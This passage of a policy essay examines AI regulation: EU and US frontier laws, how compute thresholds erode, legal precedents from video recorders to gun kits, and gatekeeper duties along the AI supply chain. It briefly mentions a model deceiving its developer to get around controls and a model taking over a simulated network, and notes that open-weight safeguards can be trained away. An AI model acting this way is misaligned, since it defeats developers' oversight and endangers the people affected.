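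The EU has postponed a different part of its AI law, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or education. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the change was still under discussion.

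The US federal government has tried to override the state laws but has not yet succeeded. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order itself does not override any state law. Congress can do so within its constitutional powers, and California's statute expressly gives way to any federal law that does.

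Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft in June 2026 that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

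The dispute was still going on at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive for now but think a federal standard is possible.

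### Few suppliers and many users

These legislators regulate developers because so many users might do harm, much as nuclear inspectors watch enrichment plants so that they don't have to watch everyone who might want a bomb. Their rules depend on the assumption that the models capable of serious harm come from a small number of companies that a government can identify and fine. That was a fair description in 2024. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that "a handful of companies" made the models with systemic risk, and added that this might change.

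Some people who could make a model more dangerous are already outside the rules. Someone might download the open weights of a frontier model and cheaply train away its safeguards. California would not count that person as a frontier developer, because its definition covers only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computation. Similarly, the EU's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A programmer who publishes a platform for running agents, such as Cairn, hasn't trained a model at all.

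The revenue test also leaves out start-ups with rich investors and no sales. Such a company could train a model as capable as the leaders' and avoid nearly all of the American duties until it began to earn money. California's legislators wanted to spare small companies, and revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

The American definition of catastrophic risk also reflects an older picture of danger, in which a single event does enormous damage. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. If AI led to 100,000 extra break-ins a year, each costing the victim $50,000, the losses would total $5 billion, but each incident would fall far below the threshold. A computer attack also counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human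 supervision, so an attack in which a criminal closely directed an agent might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no minimum for a single incident and includes harm that spreads widely.

Both state laws exclude risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Legislators thus carried the old protection for published knowledge into the new statutes. The exclusion makes sense for a chatbot that repeats an encyclopaedia. It should matter less when a model tutors someone or does the work itself, but a developer could argue that each fact in the conversation was already published.

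### How a compute threshold erodes

A fixed threshold covers less and less of what is dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ.

The time it takes to fall from C₀ to some lower amount C₁ is therefore

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log r.

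If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, one that now takes 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ in about two years and one month (log 10 / log 3 years).

The cost of training falls too. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. The table follows one capability, assuming chip prices stay the same.

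| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of the training run | Above a fixed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million | At the American line; above the EU's |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | Above the EU's only |
| 2.1 | 10²⁵ | $14 million | At the EU's line |
| 4.2 | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | Neither |
| 6.3 | 10²³ | $140,000 | Neither |

On these assumptions, a well-funded university department could train a model within about four years that only a large company can afford to train today. It would also need the right methods and data, but methods tend to spread.

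The threefold rate is close to the best-known estimate. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving roughly every eight months, or falling 2.8-fold each year. Their plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months. A tenfold fall would take less than a year and a half if the computation halved every five months, and almost four years if it halved every 14.

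That study used models released up to 2023, and the pace may have changed. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of using a model was falling 13-fold a year, but that price also depends on cheaper chips and competition between sellers. If the computation needed for training fell that fast, a tenfold drop would take 11 months. The figure for training is uncertain, but on any of these estimates, the American threshold could, well before the end of the decade, miss a capability it now covers.

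Computation is an imperfect guide to capability in other ways. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one to get some of its ability with less computation, and reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model after the main training run. California's statute includes the computation used for reinforcement learning in its total. Improvements that users add afterwards, such as better scaffolding, are hard to count under any of the three laws.

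Still, legislators had good reasons to base the threshold on computation. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can tell whether the law will apply. Tests of dangerous capabilities come later and are easier to dispute. A computation threshold also spares the great majority of AI developers from testing anything.

### Which way to move the threshold

The obvious remedy is to update the number. The AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission has the power to make them. California's legislators considered giving the state's attorney general a similar power. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they chose annual recommendations from the Department of Technology instead, so the legislature has to change the definition.

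Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should rise as leading developers use more computation if it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, but fall about threefold a year if it is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability. California has told its Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", which would probably mean raising the threshold. The law would then stop covering last year's dangerous capability just as more developers became able to reproduce it.

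Lowering the threshold over time would eventually extend the law to almost anyone who trained a general-purpose model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission uses 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and followed a fixed capability downwards would reach that level in a little over six years. Officials would then be trying to supervise hobbyists with rules written for companies worth billions.

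The Commission's power to designate individual models avoids some of this, because it can cover an unusually dangerous small model without covering every model of that size, but somebody has to find the model first. Developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the main test, but a small developer below the compute threshold may not know that its model qualifies. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found that the EU's AI Office was likely to have too few staff and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

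### Buying warning time

The best defence of these laws is that they were meant to give early warning, not to cover every dangerous model. New capabilities usually appear first at the few developers with the most computation. If those developers have to look for dangers and report them, governments and potential victims get some notice before the same capability reaches everyone else. California's legislators gave this as a reason for their statute, writing that they wanted to "alert policymakers and the public" to serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded that smaller developers' models might later pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be needed.

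This is a good argument, and recent experience supports it. When Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, only selected organisations had access to the model. Officials who learned of that result had time to prepare for less careful people getting a similar model.

The time they get depends on who follows the leader. A developer that could afford only a hundredth of the leader's computation would be about four years behind at the threefold rate, and a little under two years behind at the 13-fold rate. But most attackers will download a model rather than train one, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. The warning therefore lasts only until the fastest follower publishes its model's weights, even if nearly every other developer is years behind.

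Some of the reporting duties are slow compared with a gap of months. In California, large developers normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, so half of a six-month lead could pass before the state receives one. They may publish their report on a new model on the day they release it. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish an anonymised annual summary of safety incidents, but the incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

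The definition of an incident is also narrow. OpenAI probably had no duty under the California statute to report the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in met each of those conditions. The public learned what had happened because the two companies chose to publish an account.

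Nuclear inspectors help keep plutonium away from people who should not have it, but officials warned about a dangerous AI model may be unable to stop its release. Under the two American statutes, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, but an official cannot forbid a release merely because the model is dangerous. The EU can order a company to reduce its model's risks, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, but neither step affects copies of weights that are already public.

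## Whether general law kept up with earlier technologies

Laws built on compute thresholds may be out of date within a few years, and some legal scholars think legislatures should mostly stop writing laws of that kind. In their view, general rules on negligence, property, fraud and crime worked for earlier inventions and will work for AI. Three technologies are a good test of this view because each made a hard task easy: copying a recording, following a person's movements, and making a gun.

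### The case for leaving the law alone

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson argues that people tend to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then pass laws that age badly. After Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake for lifts in 1854, courts dealt with lift accidents by asking whether someone had failed to take reasonable care, as they would for a badly kept haystack. Legislators also wanted special rules. Minnesota required lift operators to be licensed, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. A century later, a psychiatrist's claim that comic books caused juvenile delinquency led to Senate hearings, and publishers censored themselves for decades to avoid regulation.

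Dickinson thinks such mistakes are hard to avoid. The largest companies have the most at stake in a new law and know the most about the technology, so legislators depend on their advice. California legislators relied partly on language from industry lobbyists when they hurried through a privacy law in 2018, and large firms could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Legislators also lack knowledge that nobody could collect for them, because much of it exists only in the heads of people making particular choices. Scientists have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about moderate drinking, so Dickinson doubts that anyone can write wise rules for generative AI now. Detailed agency rules also tend to stay in place because the procedures for changing them are so burdensome.

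His best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress wrote it in 1986 with "the technologically sophisticated criminal" in mind. Ten years later, when ordinary people had computers too, Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. An employee who checked personal email at work, against company policy, was arguably committing a federal crime until the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren*.

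*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) advises learning before legislating. Lawsuits reveal facts about failures that no legislature could have foreseen, and judges can refine a standard such as "reasonable care" as the facts accumulate. A bad statute is harder to get rid of because businesses reorganise around it.

This is a strong argument against detailed rules written in a hurry, but general law kept up less well than it suggests. One of Dickinson's own footnotes cites an 1895 Wisconsin case in which a court dismissed a claim against a lift manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. The judges reasoned that lifts could not be called imminently dangerous because they were in universal use. General law eventually abandoned the contract requirement in *MacPherson* and the cases that followed, but this did not help people injured before then.

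Dickinson and Frazier also say that the common law has long handled complex products such as medicines and aircraft, but it had a good deal of help from statutes. In 1937 an American company sold a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. Federal officials could seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

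### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made the best-known defence of general law at a conference on internet law, where he argued that the field hardly existed. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) compares it to a course on horses, in which students would read cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, without learning the principles of contract and tort that explain all these cases. He added that whatever he knew about computer networks would be outdated in five years, so any attempt to tailor the law to them was futile.

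He also considered what should happen when technology makes a wrong easier to commit. Cheaper copying might tempt more people to break the law, he said, so the government might need more prosecutors. But he said that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". If he was right, old rules can stay the same when many more people become capable of breaking them, and only enforcement needs to increase.

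Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, markets and what he called architecture, the way the physical or digital world is built. For example, an object that is too heavy to lift is hard to steal. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not, so a ban on selling pornography to children worked much worse online even if its wording was the same.

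Lawmakers can respond by changing the architecture. Lessig suggested requiring browsers to offer a children's mode that websites would have to respect. This was practical because two companies made about 90% of browsers. He conceded in a footnote that governments have less power over open-source software, since users can remove whatever the law requires.

Lessig has the stronger argument about skill. A lack of skill keeps people from breaking into computers much as a lack of strength keeps them from stealing safes, and no statute had to mention it. Once that barrier falls, a government could hire more prosecutors as one substitute, but it may need far more than it will pay for. Lessig also anticipates the problem with open-weight models in his footnote.

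In practice, lawmakers followed both men. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, note that courts kept applying ordinary tort and contract law to the internet, while Congress also wrote special statutes, including its 1998 laws on online copyright and children's privacy. They quote a later statement by Lessig that judges should normally stick to settled doctrine, except when technology has changed fundamentally and the consequences are severe.

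### Copying at home and online

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975. Universal and Disney sued the following year, arguing that Sony was responsible for customers who recorded programmes without permission. The case lasted until 1984, when the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The majority held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, an exception that permits some unauthorised copying. It also held that a company may sell a copying machine "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if some buyers use it illegally.

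The delay did some good in this case. By the time of the trial, both sides had surveys showing that people mostly used their recorders to watch programmes at a more convenient hour. The film industry's chief lobbyist had compared the recorder to the Boston Strangler, but within a few years of the ruling the studios were earning more from videocassettes than from cinema tickets. If a legislature had banned the recorder in 1976, that business would not have developed.

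The internet made copying easier still. Napster appeared in June 1999 and let people search one another's computers for music. It soon had tens of millions of users. Record companies sued in December. In February 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against Napster, which shut down its service that July. The *Sony* rule did not protect Napster, because it ran the central index that its users searched, so it could see which songs they were sharing and block those songs.

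Newer file-sharing programs had no central index. Two lower courts held that *Sony* protected the companies behind them, including Grokster, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2005. The justices left the *Sony* rule in place and held that a company is liable if it encourages people to infringe copyright, as Grokster had done by trying to attract former Napster users. They noted that failing to filter out copyrighted songs would not by itself make a company liable.

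Meanwhile, the record companies were suing individual users. They began with 261 people in September 2003 and had sued about 35,000 by the end of 2008. Most defendants settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who went to trial over 24 songs, ended up owing $222,000. The suits may have frightened people at first. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% in the months around the first suits, though the suits also gave respondents a reason to lie.

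The threat of a lawsuit was small for any one user. If 20 million Americans were sharing files, and the companies sued 7,000 of them a year and each settled for $4,000, the expected cost of sharing would have been $1.40 per user per year. In December 2008 the industry said it would stop suing users in bulk and instead ask internet providers to warn their customers.

American revenue from recorded music fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014. Economists disagree about how much of this fall illegal copying caused, since people also stopped buying whole albums to get one song. Revenue recovered once subscription services made it easier to listen legally than to steal. Easterbrook had foreseen something like this when he suggested that computers would make songs easier to copy but would also make licences cheaper to sell.

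Courts dealt with Napster in less than two years and with its decentralised successors in about four, but suits against users achieved little. The courts' rulings would help less against the developer of an open-weight model. Such a model clearly has lawful uses, and most developers don't encourage crime, so a court that applied the rules of *Sony* and *Grokster* by analogy would probably find for the developer.

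### Following people for pennies

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court let police follow a suspect's car with a radio beeper without a warrant, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. The suspect warned that the police might one day track everybody around the clock. The Court replied that if this ever happened, there would be "time enough then" to decide whether different rules applied.

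In 2005 police attached a GPS device to a car used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner suspected of dealing drugs, and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. The majority opinion relied on the physical attachment of the device. But five justices, in separate opinions, thought that tracking someone for so long invades privacy however the police do it.

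One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Alito recognised that the old rule had relied on an unwritten condition, that long surveillance was difficult, and that this condition no longer held.

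Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the hourly cost of surveillance. Digital Trends reports the paper's lowest estimate for tracking a phone. The right-hand column below shows each hourly cost multiplied by the 672 hours in four weeks.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
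| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $242 |
| Phone records, cheapest case | $0.04 | $27 |

Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that a new method of tracking probably violates the Fourth Amendment if it costs a tenth or less of the method it replaces. GPS tracking was 28 times cheaper than having officers follow a suspect, according to Soltani's summary of the study, quoted by IAPP, and the table shows a far larger gap over four weeks. A beeper wouldn't meet the threshold for a probable violation, because it saved less than two-thirds of the cost of following a suspect with five cars. Officers still had to drive near enough to pick up its signal, and two agents alone cost $100 an hour. Although the tenfold threshold is arbitrary and the figures leave out equipment and the time officers spend studying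 the results, a judge could apply the rule.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the protection to phone location records. In 2011, police investigating a series of robberies had requested such records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company, and they obtained 127 days of them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the police should have had a warrant, even though the records belonged to the company. In 2011 alone, phone companies answered about 1.3 million requests from American law enforcement for customer information, some of it about locations. Courts can throw out evidence from an unlawful search, but they cannot restore the privacy of people the police never charged.

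These rulings bind only governments. Since 2021 anyone has been able to buy an Apple tag for $29 and hide it in a former partner's car. Stalking was already a crime, but the law did not help victims discover that they were being followed. Apple and Google have since changed their phones to warn people about unknown tags moving with them, which is close to what Lessig meant by changing the architecture.

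### Restoring an old balance

A few months before *Jones*, Orin Kerr (2011) offered a general explanation for decisions like it in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. He argues that judges try to keep the balance of power between police and suspects roughly where it was. If a new technology makes evidence much easier to get, judges tighten the limits on the police, and if it makes evidence much harder to get, they loosen them (passage quoted in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine*, 2020).

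Judges have both loosened and tightened limits on police searches to correct for new technology. In 1925, the Supreme Court let police search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect it held illegal goods, because bootleggers could drive off before an officer found a judge. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's mobile phone, though not their pockets, because a phone can reveal far more than anyone used to carry. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr regards *Riley* and *Carpenter* as proof that equilibrium adjustment is now the Supreme Court's own method.

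The method is attractive partly because judges who disagree about the ideal amount of privacy can still agree that a new device has upset the old arrangement. But they need some way to measure the change. The law professor Paul Ohm has suggested that solving a crime should take as long, on average, as it did in the past. Bankston and Soltani discuss this idea before turning to cost.

The Court reasoned differently in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). It required police to get a warrant before scanning a house with a heat-sensing camera, but limited the ruling to devices that are not "in general public use". Under that test, people may lose protection as more of their neighbours acquire the device, even though its spread makes them easier to spy on.

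Judges could try to restore a balance that AI has upset. If AI makes attackers harder to identify, Kerr's theory predicts that courts will let police get records from AI companies more easily. Courts can also require more precautions under negligence law as attacks become more likely. But courts have unusual control over the police, who lose evidence when they ignore a ruling. Courts lack similar control over anonymous attackers, and can act only through companies that can still stop them.

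Kerr also argues that this method works only if judges wait for a technology to settle. If they rule while it is still changing, they may correct for an effect that soon disappears. That advice was sensible for GPS, but it is harder to follow for AI models, which change every few months and may never settle.

### Guns from a kit

From about 2013, American companies sold kits for making guns at home. The companies said the main part was unfinished and therefore not yet a firearm, so they put no serial number on it and did not check buyers' backgrounds. The buyer had to drill a few holes and assemble the pieces. One person who had never seen such a kit made a working pistol in 21 minutes with the help of YouTube videos.

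Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In August 2022 a rule from the federal firearms agency, the ATF, began treating kits as firearms if the buyer could readily turn them into working guns. Sellers then had to get licences, put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. Lower courts struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court let it stay in force during the appeal and upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025).

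The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a bullet. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often name an unfinished thing after what it is for, as when someone calls an unassembled IKEA table a table. The drafters of 1968 had used words broad enough to cover at least some gun kits, so the Court did not have to stretch the law in the way it had rejected when it refused to call an aeroplane a motor vehicle. The Court left open how unfinished a kit must be to escape the rule. The rule also does not stop people from making guns without a kit.

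This history gives some support to both sides. A flexible phrase still applied after the technology changed, as Dickinson would expect, and in 2023 Los Angeles used an ordinary lawsuit to get a $5 million settlement from the largest kit maker. But the phrase came from a statute about guns, and an agency had to apply it to kits. Dickinson remarks that the law of assault is the same whether a robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun. That is true of the victim's claim against the robber, but a law against robbery does not help police trace the gun or keep it from someone with a violent record.

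### How long the rules took

| Technology | When the capability spread | When a workable rule arrived | Who made it | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home video recording | From 1975 | 1984 | Supreme Court | Little; the studios later profited |
| Music sharing | From 1999 | 2001 for central services, 2005 for decentralised ones | Federal courts | Lost sales of disputed size; about 35,000 people sued |
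| Cheap location tracking by police | Early 2000s | 2012 for GPS, 2018 for phone records | Supreme Court | An unknown number of people tracked without a warrant |
| Gun kits | From about 2013 | 2022, upheld in 2025 | ATF, then the Supreme Court | About 45,000 suspected home-made guns recovered by police from 2016 to 2021, 692 of them in homicide or attempted homicide cases |

Calling these rules workable overstates their success. File-sharing continued after *Grokster*, for example, and some people who used home-made guns would have found other guns.

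The delays ranged from under two years to roughly 15 years. Courts were quickest with Napster, where they could order one company to stop. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so if a court took as long over a dangerous capability in a closed model as it did over Napster, anyone might be able to download a similar model before the ruling.

### The myth of the superuser

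Lawmakers can also go wrong by exaggerating how many people are capable of harm. In *The Myth of the Superuser* (2008), Ohm argued that fear of the "superuser", a person with almost unlimited technical power, dominated debates about computer crime. Such people exist, but Ohm thought they were too rare to matter much in most policy debates. Legislators who feared them wrote broad, vague laws, which superusers evaded and prosecutors used against ordinary people. Ohm therefore proposed a presumption against new laws aimed at superusers, and asked for better evidence of how likely the feared harm was.

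The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits this description well. But Ohm's argument depended on skilled attackers being rare, and AI has made that assumption much less true for some kinds of computer crime. An unskilled French speaker attacked more than 50 European organisations, so a legislator who worries about such people is not imagining a superuser. Ohm's warning is still largely sound in biology. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from models, so a law that assumed any chatbot user could make a virus would make the mistake Ohm described.

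Ohm's concern about broad laws matters even more now, because the same agents that break into websites also write code and test security for millions of law-abiding people. A vague ban on "dangerous" uses of agents could apply to many of these people. Ohm also warned that computer experts are as prone to exaggeration as anyone else. AI companies know their models best, but they may gain customers by calling their own models powerful, or gain protection from competition by calling rivals' models dangerous. In 2025, according to Dickinson, OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek.

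### Where AI fits the pattern

Like the earlier cases, AI-assisted break-ins are numerous, most of the losses are financial, and no single one is likely to ruin a country. If judges or legislators choose a bad rule, they will see the results and can change it, as the Supreme Court did when it narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Dickinson and Frazier's advice to learn first is reasonable here, if somebody is actually collecting the evidence.

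Courts may see less of that evidence than they did in the past. Record companies could find people who shared music because their computers offered the songs publicly. Home-made guns turn up at crime scenes, and GPS tracker evidence at trials. But the victim of a computer break-in may never learn who did it or whether AI was involved, and companies often keep quiet about attacks. The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly involve known users, so judges could hear many of them and still learn little about anonymous attacks with open-weight models.

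The music industry's recovery is also a poor guide. Most people who copied songs wanted music, and companies won them back by selling it conveniently. A convenient legal product would not stop someone who wants to extort money from a hospital.

The comparison fails for catastrophes. If AI eventually helps someone release an engineered pathogen, judges may have no series of smaller disputes to learn from, and nobody could compensate the dead. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that a good rule would prevent. If the rule takes nine years to arrive, as the rule for the video recorder did, the chance that the catastrophe happens first is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%.

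Early laws can also cause deaths. Dickinson points out that drug regulators are blamed when they approve a harmful medicine but seldom when they delay a good one, so they tend to be too cautious. A broad law on AI in biology could similarly slow vaccine research, and no one could identify the people who died as a result. This is a good reason to keep such a law narrow, but a much weaker reason to wait for the first disaster before passing one. Dickinson and Frazier don't go that far, and they accept targeted, temporary statutes for truly novel risks that could affect a whole society.

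## Placing duties on the few actors who remain and strengthening defences

Governments can't watch everyone who might launder money, so they make banks check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. The same approach may work for AI. When wrongdoers are too numerous or too well hidden to police, the law can put a duty on someone whose help they all need. Such a duty works best at a chokepoint, a step that many users must pass through and few suppliers control.

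### What makes a good gatekeeper

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) is the classic account of this strategy. Reinier Kraakman, an American legal scholar, studied people such as accountants, who can stop a company's fraud by refusing to approve its accounts. Gatekeeper liability penalises them if they go along with it. Kraakman judged such liability by four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) applies to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

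- Practicable penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers themselves.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
- Gatekeepers can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other suppliers they might try.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

AI-assisted break-ins often meet the condition about penalties, because victims and police frequently fail to find the attacker. AI companies have some reasons to prevent these break-ins, such as protecting their reputations, but they bear little of the loss when a customer steals from someone else. The condition about other suppliers is much harder to meet, because nine companies that turn a criminal away achieve little if a tenth does not.

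Kraakman also described several roles for gatekeepers. A bouncer turns away people who look suspicious, a whistleblower reports them, and a chaperone monitors a client over a long relationship. A company can play all three roles while its model is closed, because customers use the model on its servers, but it loses this ability once it publishes the model's weights.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a 2017 article on corporate wrongdoing, argues that such duties are hard to justify because they make sense only if they deter wrongdoing more cheaply than holding the wrongdoers or their companies liable. That is difficult to show for a fraud inside a company with assets and a known address, but easier for anonymous strangers, since holding them liable achieves little.

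Gatekeeper duties can also backfire, as Zittrain shows with two early internet cases. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, partly because the court believed the company could not screen uploads. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's message because Prodigy did screen messages. A company could therefore reduce its liability by not screening. Congress overturned the Prodigy decision with Section 230 the next year.

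AI developers face a similar temptation not to monitor their users. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims are suing OpenAI over its response to messages that it saw only because it monitored its users. If lawmakers want gatekeepers to keep watch, they therefore have to require monitoring, not merely punish gatekeepers for how they respond to what they see.

### From chips to users

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into seven stages, each with people who might prevent harm. The table lists some of the duties the paper discusses.

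| Stage | Examples | Possible duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | NVIDIA, TSMC | Obey export controls; build in ways to detect large training runs | Cannot separate good uses from bad ones |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Check who is renting computing power | Customers can go to foreign providers |
| Data suppliers | Scale AI, web scrapers | Get consent for sensitive data | Suppliers are hard to define and may be abroad |
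| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Test models and report incidents | Hard to define "safe enough" |
| Application deployers | Character.AI, Cursor | Report malfunctions; pay for defects | Products fall between regulators |
| Enabling platforms | Online marketplaces, TaskRabbit | Check buyers of sensitive goods | Huge volume; AI purchases look like human ones |
| End users | Businesses, individuals | Obey existing criminal and civil law | Many are anonymous or abroad |

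The earliest stages of the AI supply chain have the fewest suppliers. NVIDIA has 80–95% of the AI chip design market, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use. Chips are also easier to control than knowledge, because nobody can copy one by downloading it.

But a chip seller doesn't know whether a chip will help to design a vaccine or a weapon. Controls are more precise near the end of the chain, where a marketplace can see that someone is buying a restricted chemical, but there are many more companies to supervise at that point. The US government has also wavered over chip controls. In December 2025 it announced that NVIDIA could sell its advanced H200 chips to China.

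### Checking who rents computers

A cloud provider is well placed to control who gets access to computing power. It already measures how much each customer uses for billing, and it can cut a customer off at once, much as a bank freezes an account. The largest providers are American, so the United States alone could regulate much of the market.

President Trump's first administration ordered checks on foreign cloud customers in 2021, and President Biden's administration expanded the plan in 2023. Cloud providers would have to identify these customers and tell the government when one used more than a certain amount of computing power. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Curl and Rozenshtein still described the checks as "in flux" in March 2026.

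Such checks could reveal a foreign group secretly training a powerful model, but they would miss most people who only want to use one. If the Cairn hacker had spent the whole $5,000 renting chips at $2 an hour, that would have bought 2,500 chip-hours, or 1/28,000 of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes. A reporting threshold low enough to cover that hacker would also cover many start-ups and university laboratories.

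Identity checks without a threshold might help police trace an attacker afterwards. But criminals can use stolen identities, foreign providers or their own machines.

### Screening orders for DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and ask why the customer wants it. Such screening fits Kraakman's conditions better than cloud checks do. The company sees exactly what it is selling, and few customers have a lawful need for the DNA of a dangerous virus, so it can investigate each suspicious order. Screening also works against trained biologists, who may have the practical skill and lack only the pathogen. They are the people AI seems most likely to make capable of a biological attack.

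In the United States, most screening has been voluntary. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had common screening rules since 2009, and its members reportedly have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

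Screening can also be evaded easily. In an authorised test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. AI may make evasion easier. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Updated software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

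An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose every company screens, and each would catch a disguised order 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, someone who tries 20 companies has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of getting the DNA from at least one. If companies shared their refusals, the first to catch the order could warn the other 19. The White House proposed sharing of this kind in July 2025. It would not help against someone who owned a machine for making DNA, unless the manufacturer had built screening into the machine.

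### Powerful models for vetted users

A developer can act as a gatekeeper by offering its most capable model only to people it has checked. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did this with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that nobody knew about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

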